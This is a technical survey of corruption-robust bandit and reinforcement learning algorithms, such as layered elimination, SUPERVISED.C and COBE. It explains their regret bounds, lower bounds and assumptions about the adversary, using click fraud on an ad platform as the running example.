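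$$\text{Regret} = O\!\left(\sum_{a \neq a^*} \frac{KC\log(KT/\delta) + \log T}{\Delta(a)}\,\log(KT/\delta)\right).$$

Here a* is the best arm and Δ(a) is the gap of arm a. For arms with gaps below 1/√T, the term in the formula would be very large, so a loss of order √T replaces it. With no corruption, the bound is log T times that of ordinary active arm elimination. The two-learner version avoids this extra factor only because it is given C.

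The bound also holds if C, in the term for arm a, counts only the corruption of arm a or of the best arm, whichever is larger. Bots that fake clicks on a third ad therefore do not delay the removal of B.

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) later replaced the product of C and 1/Δ with a separate term of order KC.

### Why regret has to grow with C

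If false clicks are worth nothing to the platform, no algorithm can avoid a loss proportional to C. Suppose real visitors always click on one ad and never on the other, and bots make the two look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can only guess, so it loses C/2 clicks on average. In a similar example by Gupta and colleagues, the attacker swaps the two rewards at random, and the loss is proportional to C even if the learner knows C.

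Lykouris and colleagues also proved a lower bound for the case where corrupted rewards count as real. In this setting, a learner that chooses the better-looking arm during the attack makes no mistake at the time, so the attacker has to cause a loss afterwards. The bound applies to any algorithm whose regret with two arms is of order log T/Δ on clean data.

In an uncorrupted problem, suppose arm 1 has mean reward ½ − Δ and arm 2 has mean reward ½. To keep regret low, the algorithm can play arm 1 only about log T/Δ² times. Part of the run can be divided into about log T periods, each twice as long as all the time before it. At least one period must then contain, in expectation, only a constant number of plays of arm 1. This period runs from some round C to round 3C.

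Now suppose arm 1's true reward is ½ + Δ, but the attacker lowers it to ½ − Δ for the first C rounds. Until round C, the algorithm behaves as it did in the clean problem. With constant probability, it tries arm 1 too few times in the next 2C rounds to detect the change. In that case, it loses about 2ΔC over those rounds, having gained only about ΔC by playing arm 2 during the attack, so its net loss is proportional to C.

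Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, obtained regret that grows only as √C. The apparent contradiction with the linear dependence on C comes from how Ito measures regret. Ito's measure counts corrupted losses as real and averages over runs, so gains in some runs can offset large losses in others. Regret on the clean losses can differ from it by up to 2C and still depends linearly on C. The clean measure is the appropriate one for click fraud because the platform wants clicks from real visitors.

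### The cost of not knowing C

Castiglioni and Stradi (2026) studied a related pricing problem in *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing*. In each round, a seller posts a price and learns only whether the buyer accepts it. The product's value to the buyer depends linearly on d known features, and up to C of the responses are false. The solution uses a median when C is known and random checks when it is unknown.

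In a simplified version for known C, the seller also learns whether each price was close to the product's value to the buyer. The algorithm stores the useful observations in 2C + 1 separate sets. Each false response can corrupt at most one set, so at least C + 1 remain uncorrupted. The algorithm computes a conservatively low estimate of the new buyer's value from each set, and the seller posts the median of these estimates. The full version does not need the extra information and has regret of order Cd + d² log T.

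If the corruption level C is unknown, the seller cannot choose the number of sets, so the algorithm keeps a single set and occasionally posts a slightly higher price at random. If the buyer accepts, the current estimate is probably too low, so the algorithm discards the set and starts again. These checks can lose sales when the estimate is right, but checking too rarely would let an error persist.

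Castiglioni and Stradi proved that some extra regret is unavoidable when the corruption level C is unknown. Even if all buyers value the product equally, an algorithm that doesn't know C cannot guarantee, with probability 1 − 1/T, regret of order C plus a term that grows more slowly than log² T. An algorithm that knows C can achieve regret of order C + log T.

### What the layered guarantee assumes

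The bound is useful only if the total corruption, C, is small compared with the length of the run, T. If an attacker corrupts a fixed fraction of the rounds, C grows in proportion to T, and so does the time the first robust layer needs to remove a bad arm. A longer run therefore does not make the bound useful.

The algorithm must also make a new random draw of the layer in every round. If layer 7 took every 128th round, an attacker with 100 units of corruption could place them all in those rounds, and the layer would have 100 corrupted rounds instead of an average of 0.78. An attacker could do the same if they could predict the random number generator. The defence also requires that the attacker commit to each round's corruption before seeing the draw.

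*Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) argues that this last condition is unrealistic, because a malicious user sees a recommendation before responding to it. Whether bots satisfy the condition depends on how we count corruption. A bot that always clicks on B and never on A has chosen its response to each ad before the platform draws one, so it satisfies the condition if every bot visit counts as one unit, including visits that change nothing. Malware in real visitors' browsers violates the condition, because it can wait until a visitor sees A and suppress only that click.

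### When the attacker sees the chosen action

Kang, Hsieh and Lee (2023) studied two kinds of adversary in *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions*. The weak adversary chooses its corruption before the learner picks an arm, while the strong one sees the learner's choice first, as in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020).

Rare sampling no longer dilutes the corruption when the adversary is strong. Suppose malware deletes every click on A in the two-ad example. It acts only when the platform shows A, so it deletes any click on A that a slow layer would have recorded. The slow layer's data on A is therefore as badly corrupted as the fast layer's.

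After about 343,000 page views, layers 1 to 7 have all dropped A, and the attacker has deleted only about 5,400 clicks. The slower layers get too few page views to drop B before the run ends. The platform loses nearly 200,000 clicks. A weak adversary would have to make A worthless in all 343,000 page views to have the same effect, removing about 171,000 potential clicks.

#### A layered algorithm for similar arms

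Kang and colleagues worked on problems with infinitely many arms, such as all prices between 0 and 1, where similar arms have similar average rewards (the Lipschitz condition). Their algorithm, RMEL, runs layers at different rates, as before. Each layer divides the arms into regions, drops those with poor rewards and divides the rest more finely. When a slow layer drops a region, the faster layers drop it too. In the easiest problems, where few arms are close to the best, RMEL's regret against a weak adversary is of order √(CT), apart from logarithmic factors. When C is zero, it is of order √T.

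The theorem does not cover strong adversaries, but RMEL performed well against two strong attacks in simulations. In half of the rounds where the learner chose a good arm, one attack pushed that arm's reward below the worst arm's. In one test of 50,000 rounds, a corruption budget of 3,000 raised the regret of a standard algorithm from 367 to 10,884. RMEL's regret rose only from 512 to 922, and to 624 when the attacker had to commit first. Kang and colleagues adapted both attacks from earlier work on other bandit problems, so an attack designed to exploit the layers might do much more damage.

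#### Why no algorithm is safe when C is unknown

Kang and colleagues also proved that every algorithm with low regret on clean data is vulnerable to a strong adversary when C is unknown. In their simplest example, the arms are the numbers from 0 to 1. The best arm is at 0.25 and gives a reward of 0.25, while every arm above 0.5 gives a reward of 0. Suppose an algorithm's expected regret without corruption is at most R. Each play above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the regret, so the algorithm makes at most 4R such plays on average, and at most 8R with probability at least one half.

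In a modified version of the problem, the rewards of arms above 0.5 rise steadily to 0.5 at the far end, which becomes the best arm. Whenever the algorithm plays an arm above 0.5, the attacker sets its reward to zero. Each change uses at most 0.5 of the attacker's budget, so a budget of 4R covers 8R plays. The algorithm receives the same rewards as in the original problem, so it explores no more than it did there and loses at least 0.25 in nearly every round. If R is 1,000 and the run has a million rounds, a budget of 4,000 causes a loss of at least 248,000.

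An algorithm that learns faster on clean data can be attacked with less corruption, because it tries arms that look bad less often. According to *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026), a similar trade-off holds for linear bandits, where rewards depend linearly on d features. If an algorithm's regret on clean data is R, corruption of order R/d can force a loss proportional to T.

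If the platform knows an upper limit on C, wider intervals still work against a strong adversary. For unknown C, Wang and colleagues designed an algorithm that does not rely on random draws. Its phases double in length, and it halves the amount of corruption it assumes in each new phase, starting from a capped value. Once the assumed amount falls below the true C, the algorithm may drop the best arm, but the intervals still allow for some corruption, so an arm with a similar reward remains.

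This algorithm's regret is of order √(KT) + KC², ignoring logarithmic factors. Its clean regret is much higher than the log T of ordinary elimination, but an attacker could ruin any algorithm with clean regret of order log T with a budget of only about log T. Wang and colleagues proved that for algorithms with clean regret of order √T, no additive bound can grow more slowly than C².

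## Layered learners in reinforcement learning with many states

In a bandit, every layer can try every arm, so a slow but robust layer can identify the bad arms from its own data, but in a Markov decision process a layer learns only about the states it reaches. Lykouris and colleagues addressed this problem in a 2019 paper on episodic reinforcement learning, revised in 2021. Like the bandit algorithm, their algorithm, SUPERVISED.C (Supervised Value Iteration with Corruptions), uses some layers much more rarely than others, but it changes how the layers choose actions, share data and take turns.

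Here C is the number of corrupted episodes, and the algorithm does not need C as an input. As with the bandit algorithm, the attacker must commit to its corruption before the learner makes its random draws.

### Plain elimination on long episodes

Active arm elimination can fail badly, even without an attacker, when it is extended in the obvious way, by keeping an active set for every state and choosing at random among the active actions. Suppose a combination lock has 20 steps and two buttons. At each step, one button leads to the next step and the other to a dead end for the rest of the episode. An episode earns a reward of 1 if all 20 choices are right and 0 otherwise.

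A learner that presses buttons at random opens the lock in about one in a million episodes (1 in 2^20). Until then it receives only zero rewards, as it would if the lock contained no reward. In a lock without a reward, every button is equally good, so a learner whose confidence intervals are valid for both locks cannot eliminate any button.

Lykouris and colleagues turned this example into a lower bound. It applies to any algorithm that chooses uniformly among the actions it has not ruled out, provided its intervals are valid with probability at least one half. With A actions and H steps per episode, there is a problem on which such an algorithm has expected regret of at least K/8 after K episodes, for every K up to A^H/4. For the 20-step lock, A^H/4 is about 262,000 episodes, and each extra step doubles it. This difficulty does not arise in bandits because they have only one step, so a uniform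 choice among at most A arms tries each with probability at least 1/A.

Optimistic algorithms explore the lock much faster. The standard one is UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), which adds a bonus to each action's estimated value in every Bellman update. The bonus is large for actions with little data, and the updates carry it back to earlier states, so the learner heads for the parts of the lock it has not explored. If one try were enough to learn what a button does, UCBVI would open the lock in about 20 episodes.

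But UCBVI always chooses the action with the highest upper confidence bound, so it is vulnerable, like UCB, to a few corrupted episodes at the start.

A learner can choose actions at random in many episodes and still have low regret if it also follows an optimistic policy often enough. An earlier version of the paper included CAT-ELIM, an algorithm for clean data that chooses at random among the plausible actions throughout more than half of its episodes. With S states and T steps in total, its regret is of order √(SAT), apart from factors of H and logarithms.

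### States that the robust layer rarely sees

Each layer of SUPERVISED.C is therefore optimistic, but different layers may then visit different states. Lykouris and colleagues call this trajectory mismatch.

Suppose bot visits have caused layer 1 to rank a loud ad highest for the first page of a visit. Visitors who see this ad often move on to a page of special offers. Layer 7, which has received almost no bot visits, ranks a quiet ad highest, and visitors who see that ad rarely reach the offers page. Layer 7 therefore has little data on which ad works best on the offers page, while layer 1 keeps sending visitors there.

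Layer 7 could stop this by ruling out the loud ad on the first page, but an optimistic learner may not collect enough data to do so. Suppose layer 7's confidence interval for the value of the quiet ad runs from 4.9 to 5.1. Layer 7 stops showing the loud ad once that ad's upper limit falls below 5.1, but can rule it out only if the limit falls below 4.9. If the limit stays between 4.9 and 5.1, layer 7 collects no more data on the loud ad, and layer 1 may still use it.

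Layer 7 has to take over in the middle of some episodes, after layer 1 has brought the visitor to the offers page. Drawing one layer at random for each whole episode would not solve the problem, because layer 7 would follow its own policy from the first page.

### One episode of SUPERVISED.C

There are again about log₂ T layers, or 20 in a run of 100,000 visits with ten pages each. Each episode goes as follows:

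1. The algorithm computes a policy for every layer, starting with the most robust layer and ending with layer 1. For each layer, it works backwards from the last step and calculates an upper and a lower limit for the value of every action in every state. The layer's policy picks the action with the highest upper limit from its active set.
2. After computing a layer's policy, the algorithm passes an active set for every state and step to the layer below. It leaves out any action whose upper limit is below the highest lower limit in the set. The most robust layer starts with all the actions.
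3. Play begins in layer 1. Before every step, including the first, the algorithm either stays in the current layer or switches at random to a more robust one. It then takes the action that the current layer's policy recommends. It never returns to a less robust layer during the episode.
4. At the end, the algorithm adds the data from the whole episode to the dataset of the last layer it used.

#### Nested active sets

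The active sets are nested: a layer can only choose actions that all the more robust layers still consider plausible. Suppose layer 7 has these limits for three ads on one page:

| Ad | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Green | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Blue | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Layer 7 would show the red ad, which has the highest upper limit. It removes the blue ad from the active sets of layers 1 to 6, because 3.5 is below 4.0. If false data has given layer 6 limits of 2 to 3 for red and 5 to 6 for green, layer 6 removes the red ad, so layers 1 to 6 all show green.

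If layer 7's limits are correct, the green ad is worth at least 3.8 and the red one at most 5.0, so mistakenly showing green instead of red loses at most 1.2. The supervision works well only if layer 7's limits are narrow in the states that the less robust layers visit.

The best action in a state always survives down to the first robust layer. If a layer's limits are valid, the best action's upper limit is at least its true value, and no other action's lower limit can exceed that value because no other action has a higher true value. The proof applies this argument layer by layer from the top, and within each layer from the last step back to the first.

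The algorithm recalculates the active sets every episode, so an action that a layer leaves out can return in the next one. In the bandit algorithm, a layer drops arms permanently.

#### Switching between layers

Before each step, the probability of switching from layer ℓ to a more robust layer n is

$$\frac{2^{-(n-\ell)}}{2nH}.$$

In a ten-step episode, the probability of switching from layer 1 to layer 2 is 1 in 80 at each step, and the probability of switching to layer 7 is 2^−6/(2·7·10), or 1 in 8,960. About 82% of episodes stay in layer 1 throughout, and about 1 in 740 ends in layer 7, including those that reach it through other layers.

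More generally, an episode ends in layer ℓ with probability at most 2^−ℓ, for every layer above the first. This keeps the corruption in the robust layers' own data small, for the same reason as in bandits. The first robust layer is the first one with 2^ℓ ≥ C, which is layer 7 if C is 100. (In places the paper describes the robust layers as those with ℓ ≥ ⌈C⌉, where its argument needs ℓ ≥ ⌈log C⌉. Taken literally, the first condition would require layer 100 in this example, in a run that has only 20 layers. The main theorems use the correct condition, so the slip does not affect them.)

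Layer 7's dataset includes steps that layer 1 chose earlier in the same episodes. This does no harm, because a sample shows what an action does in a state, whichever layer chose the action. But if an attacker could wait for the switch to layer 7 and then corrupt the rest of the episode, it could concentrate its whole budget on that layer's data.

Since the switch can happen at any step, layer 7 sometimes takes over in states that it would never have reached on its own. It also needs to stay in control for the rest of the episode, because the value of an action includes the rewards that follow it. Dividing by H in the formula makes further switches rare. Lykouris and colleagues proved that a layer keeps control until the end of the episode with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%. For layer 7 in the example, the probability is at least 95%.

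### Why each layer needs two estimates

Each layer estimates an action's value twice, once from its own dataset and once from all the data collected so far. The two estimates have different bonuses, which determine the width of their confidence intervals.

The bonuses have to allow for corruption. A corrupted episode of H steps can include up to H false samples of the same state and action. Each sample consists of a reward and a next state, and a false sample can change the estimated total by up to H. C corrupted episodes can therefore shift an average over N samples by up to CH²/N.

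Layer ℓ's own dataset has N_ℓ samples of the action in question, and its local bonus is

$$b_{\text{local}} = 2H\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(64SAHT^3/\delta)}{N_\ell}} + \frac{2H^2\ln(16\ell^2/\delta)}{N_\ell}.$$

The square-root term covers ordinary sampling error. The other term allows for up to 2 ln(16ℓ²/δ) corrupted episodes, which is about 23 for layer 7 if δ is 1%. A robust layer is very unlikely to receive more than this, however large C is.

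With N samples of the same action across all layers, the global bonus is

$$b_{\text{global}} = 2H\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(64SAHT^2/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{2^\ell H^2}{N}.$$

Random sampling gives no protection here because every corrupted episode is in the data. Layer ℓ therefore allows for 2^ℓ corrupted episodes, or 128 for layer 7. This is enough when 2^ℓ ≥ C. Neither bonus can exceed H, the highest possible value. The algorithm computes an interval from each estimate, then uses the lower of the two upper limits and the higher of the two lower limits.

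The table shows layer 7's bonuses after a million episodes of ten steps, with 100 states, ten actions and δ = 1%. In the first row, the learner takes the action once in every episode. In the second, it does so only in episodes that end in layer 7.

| When the action occurs | Samples in all data | Global bonus | Samples in layer 7's data | Local bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every episode | 1,000,000 | 0.21 | 1,350 | 7.9 |
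| Only layer 7's episodes | 1,350 | 10 (the maximum) | 1,350 | 7.9 |

Values range from 0 to 10, so a bonus of 7.9 gives little information about the action. With only its own data, layer 7 could hardly restrict the other layers even after a million episodes. The global estimate solves this by letting layer 7 use the data that layer 1 collects, but this requires a larger allowance for corruption.

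The local estimate is more useful for actions that only the robust layers try. All samples of those actions are in the robust layers' own datasets, and the global bonus would allow for far more corruption than those datasets are likely to contain. The difference grows quickly with robustness. For layer 15, the global allowance is 32,768 corrupted episodes and the local allowance is about 26.

### The bound for a table of states and actions

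With probability 1−δ, apart from logarithmic and constant factors, Lykouris and colleagues proved that

$$\text{Regret} \lesssim CH^3\sqrt{SAT} + H^6\left(S^2AC + SAC^2\right).$$

A run without corruption counts as C = 1. The first term then grows with S, A and T in the same way as the best possible regret on clean data. Corruption multiplies this term by C. The S²AC term is the regret from estimating the probabilities of S possible next states for each state and action, and the SAC² term comes from the allowance for corruption in the global data. Neither term grows with T, apart from logarithms.

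#### Where the factor C comes from

As the three-ad example showed, the width of the first robust layer's intervals limits how much a misled layer can lose. The relevant intervals are those along the path the episode would follow if the robust layer took over at some step and stayed in control. But these intervals narrow only when there are episodes in which the robust layer does take over and stay in control.

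Lykouris and colleagues measure this difference with the visitation ratio, which is the probability of reaching a state and action along the hypothetical path divided by the probability of reaching them in actual play. If random elimination had to open the 20-step lock, the ratio would be 2^20, or about a million, because the right path has probability 1 under the best policy and 2^−20 under random choices. With SUPERVISED.C, if layer 7 is the first robust layer, it takes over from layer 1 at any given step of a 20-step episode with probability 1/17,920 and usually stays in control. The ratio is then at most about 19,000, and it grows in proportion to the length of the episode instead of exponentially.

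In general, the switching probability is roughly 1/(CH), up to a logarithmic factor, so the ratio is of order CH. The loss can therefore be CH times the value implied by the interval widths along the actual path, which explains the factor C in the first two terms.

#### Where C² comes from

The last step is to add up the widths over the run. After n samples of an action, the part of the bonus for sampling error is proportional to 1/√n. Over 10,000 samples, the 1/√n terms add up to about 2√10,000, or 200. Their sum over all states and actions is at most about 2√(SAT), and multiplying by the visitation ratio gives the C√(SAT) term.

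The global allowance for corruption shrinks faster, as 1/n. The sum of 1/n over 10,000 samples is only about 10, so the total over all states and actions is SA times a logarithm. However, the allowance is proportional to C, because the first robust layer allows for between C and 2C corrupted episodes. Multiplying this by the visitation ratio, which is also proportional to C, gives a factor of C².

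#### Clear differences between actions

If bad actions are clearly worse than good ones, the first term can be replaced by one that grows only logarithmically with T. Define the gap of an action in a state as the reward lost by taking it once and then playing optimally. The term is then of order CH⁴ times

$$\sum_{\text{suboptimal pairs}} \frac{H}{\text{gap}} + \frac{H^2 \times \text{number of optimal pairs}}{\text{smallest gap}},$$

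where a pair is a state and an action, and the smallest gap is the smallest one above zero. An action with half the gap costs up to twice as much, as in bandits. The extra cost for optimal pairs has no counterpart in the bandit bound, which sums only over the bad arms.

#### How large the bound is

As in bandits, some loss proportional to C is unavoidable. Regret here compares the learner with the best policy for each episode's rewards and transitions, including those of corrupted episodes. Suppose every step offers ten actions that do not affect the next state, and the attacker rewards only the action the learner is least likely to choose. The learner then finds the reward at most a tenth of the time, so it loses at least 0.9 per step, or 0.9CH over C corrupted episodes.

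The guarantee for SUPERVISED.C is much weaker than this limit. With 100 states, ten actions, ten steps per episode and C = 100, each of the two terms without √T is 10^13, even before including constants and logarithms. No learner can lose more than 1 per step, so the bound becomes informative only after about 40 trillion steps, or four trillion episodes. With C = 1, it still takes about 110 billion steps. These figures describe the worst case the proof allows, and the algorithm may do much better in practice.

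Even in very long runs, the bound is useful only if C is well below √T, which is a million for a trillion steps. Chen, Du and Jamieson improved the dependence on C in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021), but their algorithm is not computationally efficient. By contrast, SUPERVISED.C needs only one backward pass per layer in each episode.

### The bound for linear problems

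With many states, a table of values may be too large. SUPERVISED.C also works in linear MDPs with d known features, where it fits the rewards and transitions by regression instead of averaging the samples of each state and action separately. The layers, active sets and switching probabilities stay the same.

Apart from logarithms and constants, the regret is at most of order

$$CH^4\sqrt{(d^3 + dA)T} + C^2H^5\sqrt{dT}.$$

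The bound does not depend on the number of states, so it also covers problems where the learner never sees the same state twice. The first term is again a loss from learning on clean data, multiplied by C. The d³ reflects the difficulty of estimating values from d features, and A appears because the proof has to cover every active set the algorithm might use.

The C² term comes from the same two factors of C as before, but it is now multiplied by √T. In a table, the effect of a corrupted sample on an action's estimate shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of samples of that action. In regression, a corrupted sample affects the estimates for many states and actions at once, and the proof can only bound the sum of the allowances for this by a term of order √(dT).

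This makes the guarantee much less tolerant of corruption. If C is above T^(1/4), the C² term exceeds T and the bound is useless. Ignoring other factors, the limit for a trillion steps is 1,000 corrupted episodes, compared with a million in the tabular case.

### A single learner with wider intervals

For worst-case tabular problems, a much simpler method, which Lykouris and colleagues describe in an appendix, has a better guarantee. It runs a single copy of UCBVI on all the data and adds c̄H²/N to each bonus, where c̄ is the number of corrupted episodes it allows for. If C is at most c̄, its regret is of order √(SAT) + S²A + c̄SA, ignoring factors of H and logarithms, so c̄ adds a term to the regret instead of multiplying it.

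The user can choose a useful allowance without knowing C. If c̄ is √(T/(SA)), the c̄SA term equals √(SAT), so the protection does not increase the order of the regret. With a trillion steps and 1,000 pairs of states and actions, this allowance covers any C up to about 31,600. At C = 100, the leading term for SUPERVISED.C is 100 times larger than the simple method's. If C is above about 31,600, the simple method has no guarantee, but the bound for SUPERVISED.C exceeds T and is no use either.

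The layers have an advantage over the single learner when the gaps between actions are large. The single learner can allow for only about ln T corrupted episodes if its regret is to stay logarithmic in T. That is about 28 episodes in a run of a trillion steps, and the learner then has no guarantee if the number of corrupted episodes, C, is 100. SUPERVISED.C keeps a logarithmic regret bound in both cases, and that bound depends on the actual value of C.

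The layers can also help in linear problems. Ignoring factors of d and H, the single learner's allowance adds regret of order c̄√T. If it allows for T^(1/4) corrupted episodes, its regret is of order T^(3/4), even on clean data. With little corruption, SUPERVISED.C has regret of order √T. Lykouris and colleagues say SUPERVISED.C does better whenever C is clearly below T^(1/4), but their comparison omits the C² term in their theorem. With that term, the bound for SUPERVISED.C is lower only if C is below about T^(1/8). In a run of a trillion steps, this reduces the threshold from 1,000 corrupted episodes to about 32.

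Lykouris and colleagues did not test SUPERVISED.C in experiments. Their paper therefore does not show how it would perform against an actual attack, or whether it would do better than the single learner in runs too short for the bounds to apply.

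## Choosing among base learners by the rewards they earn

In SUPERVISED.C, the robust layers restrict the actions of the faster layers and so need good data on every state that the faster layers visit. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) removed this requirement by comparing only the total rewards that the base learners earn.

For problems with a table of states and actions, Wei and colleagues use the single UCBVI learner with wider confidence intervals as their base learner. It has low regret as long as its allowance for corruption is large enough. They run several copies with different allowances. If a copy earns much less than one with a larger allowance, its own allowance was probably too small.

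### A smaller allowance for learners used rarely

Learner i is designed for a corruption level C of at most 2^i. At the start of each episode, the algorithm picks learner i with probability α_i, follows its policy for the whole episode and gives the data only to that learner. If C is within that limit, the learner receives only about α_i·2^i of the corruption, so its confidence intervals need to allow for only that much. Earlier model-selection methods that chose learners by a fixed rule had to allow for the full 2^i.

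The full algorithm, COBE (Corruption-robustness through Balancing and Elimination), starts with a learner k for which 2^k is about √T. There is little point in assuming less corruption, because regret of order √T is unavoidable in the worst case. The sampling probabilities are

$$\alpha_i = 2^{k-i-1} \quad \text{for } i > k,$$

and learner k takes the remaining rounds, slightly more than half. The product α_i·2^i is then 2^(k−1) for every learner above k, and almost the same for learner k. In a run of T = 1,000,000 rounds with k = 10 and at most one unit of corruption per round, there are eleven learners, including these:

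| Learner | Corruption level it assumes | Share of rounds | Rounds, on average | Corruption it should expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | just over 1 in 2 | 500,488 | 512 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 1 in 4 | 250,000 | 512 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 1 in 32 | 31,250 | 512 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 in 2,048 | 488 | 512 |

The actual allowance is somewhat larger, to cover unlucky draws. At δ = 1% it is about 1,027 for each learner.

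A base learner's regret grows with its allowance, so equal allowances prevent any one learner from dominating the total regret. If COBE instead used all eleven learners equally often, learner 20 would have about 91,000 rounds and would have to allow for 95,000 units of corruption. It could then never rule anything out and might waste all its rounds, even without an attack. With COBE's probabilities, it can waste only about 488 rounds.

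### The test on rewards

COBE compares the learners after every round, using a subroutine called BASIC. Let S_i be the total reward learner i has earned in its n_i rounds, θ_i its allowance, and B(n_i, θ_i) the largest regret it should have if its allowance is sufficient. BASIC stops if, for some learner i and a more robust learner j,

$$\frac{S_j}{\alpha_j} - \frac{S_i}{\alpha_i} > \frac{B(n_i,\theta_i)}{\alpha_i} + \frac{8}{\alpha_j}\left(\theta_j + L + \sqrt{\alpha_j\,t\,L}\right),$$

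where t is the number of rounds so far and L = log(T/δ). Dividing a learner's reward by its sampling probability estimates what it would have earned if it had played every round, so the left side is learner j's estimated lead. The first term on the right is the regret that learner i's own guarantee permits. The second is a margin for chance and for corruption that may have inflated learner j's rewards.

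In the earlier example, ad A has a click rate of 50% and ad B has one of 30%. If an attack has left learner 10 showing B while learner 11 shows A, then after 400,000 page views learner 10 has about 60,000 clicks from 200,000 views, and learner 11 has about 50,000 from 100,000. Scaled up to all 400,000 views, these are 120,000 and 200,000 clicks, a difference of 80,000. If B(n, θ) is √n + θ, all the margins add up to about 79,800, so the difference is just large enough to stop BASIC.

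When this happens, COBE discards learner 10 and restarts with k = 11. The new learner 11 handles about half of the rounds, and each learner must now allow for 1,024 units of corruption. COBE always discards the least robust learner, even if the test failed for learners 12 and 15. This is safe because, while the total corruption is at most 2^k, all the allowances are sufficient, so the test very probably never fails.

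A learner with a wrong assumption may also stay in use because its rewards are not low enough to fail the test. The loss is then limited by the margins. If learner 14 is the first with a correct assumption, they are of order

$$\sqrt{32T} + 32\left(\sqrt{31{,}250} + 512\right) \approx 28{,}000$$

with constants left out, and C is between 8,192 and 16,384. A less frequently used learner has wider margins, but COBE needs it only when C is larger, so the loss stays proportional to C. In practice the constants matter. With the constants in the formula, if learners 10 to 12 all showed B, learner 13 could not make the test fail within a million page views.

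In COBE, as in the layered bandit algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues, a robust learner can overrule a majority of less robust ones, and no step takes a median. COBE also needs the attacker to commit before the draw. An attacker who saw the draw could aim its budget at a single learner, and each click it faked for learner 14 would count as 32 in the test. Di and Gu warn of this effect in bandits.

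### How much the bound improves

When the states and actions can be listed in a table, COBE's regret is of order √T + C, which matches a known lower bound. No earlier algorithm achieved this without knowing C. The table below compares COBE with SUPERVISED.C and the algorithm of Chen, Du and Jamieson for T = 1,000,000. It leaves out constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the problem, and uses the bounds that hold even when the differences between actions are small.

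| Algorithm | Bound | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPERVISED.C | (1+C)√T + C² | 11,100 | 111,000 | 2,001,000 |
| Chen, Du and Jamieson | √T + C² | 1,100 | 11,000 | 1,001,000 |
| COBE | √T + C | 1,010 | 1,100 | 2,000 |

At C = 1,000, the first two bounds exceed T, so they are uninformative. Methods for changing environments also handle corruption, but less well. According to Wei and colleagues, the best of these methods has a bound of √T + C^(1/3)·T^(2/3), or about 47,000 at C = 100.

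The comparison slightly favours COBE because the papers measure C differently. SUPERVISED.C counts corrupted episodes. Wei and colleagues add up how far the corruption could change a Bellman update, so one episode of H steps can count for as much as 2H. If each of 100 corrupted ten-step episodes counted for 20, C would be 2,000 and COBE's bound would be 3,000, still far below 111,000.

The size of the problem matters more. With S states and A actions, COBE's bound is √(SAT) + S²A + SAC, ignoring logarithms and factors of H. For 100 states, ten actions, T = 1,000,000 and C = 100, the three terms are about 32,000, 100,000 and 100,000. At C = 1,000, the last term alone reaches a million, as large as T, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

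### When one policy is clearly best

COBE's bound is of order √T even if nobody attacks and one policy is far better than the rest. A second algorithm, G-COBE, improves the bound to min(1/Δ, √T) + C, where Δ is the difference in expected reward between the best and second-best policies. For Δ = 0.1, C = 50 and a million episodes, the bound is 60 instead of 1,050.

G-COBE starts with a small k and runs BASIC for a limited time. It then selects the policy that learner k used most often, which is very probably the best one if 2^k is large enough compared with 1/Δ + C. It follows this policy in most episodes, and in the rest, chosen at random, it runs a copy of COBE that has to choose other policies. If the selected policy's lead over the others is too small, G-COBE increases k and starts again. Once 2^k is close to √T, it switches to ordinary COBE for the rest of the run.

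This result matters only for extremely long runs. With the paper's constants, the bound contains a fixed term of at least 28 million for a million episodes and δ = 1%. The result also requires a single best policy, because Δ is zero if two policies tie for best.

Even with a single best policy, Δ can be very small. Suppose two policies differ only in a state that 1% of episodes reach, where one action is worth 0.1 more than the other. The policies' values then differ by 0.001, so 1/Δ is 1,000. The corresponding bound for SUPERVISED.C instead uses the gap of 0.1 between the actions. Wei and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could have a bound that combines gaps between actions with a separate term of order C.

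### Linear and general function classes

COBE can use any base learner with a suitable guarantee for a known corruption level. The difficulty with many states is finding a base learner that is both robust and practical to compute. Wei and colleagues obtained these worst-case bounds in 2021:

| Problem | Computationally efficient | Computationally inefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Table of states and actions | √T + C | |
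| Linear bandit with fixed actions | √T + C | |
| Linear bandit with changing actions, linear MDP | √T + √(CT) | √T + C |
| General function classes | none | √T + √(CT) |

At C = 100 and T = 1,000,000, √T + √(CT) is 11,000, ten times the additive bound.

The extra regret comes from the way regression weights its data. In an example by Wei and colleagues, the reward is w times the chosen action, where w equals 1 but is unknown to the learner. In the first C rounds, the available actions are −1 and 1, and the attacker makes the rewards look as if w were −1. Afterwards, the only actions are −ε and ε, and the attacker no longer changes the rewards.

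A large action carries much more weight in the regression than a small one. Each early sample has weight 1 and each later one has weight ε², so the learner needs C/ε² uncorrupted samples before its estimate of w becomes positive. Until then it picks −ε instead of ε and loses 2ε per round. With C = 100 corrupted rounds and ε = 0.01, the learner picks the wrong action for a million rounds, for a total loss of about 20,000. Wider confidence intervals do not help, because they raise the upper limits of both actions equally.

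The solution is to give less weight to samples that differ greatly from the earlier data. He et al. (2022) introduced this uncertainty-weighted regression for linear bandits. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong et al., 2022) extended it to general function classes, for both bandits and MDPs. The regret of the extended algorithms is of order √T + C times a measure of how many unfamiliar inputs the learner can see before it can predict the rest.

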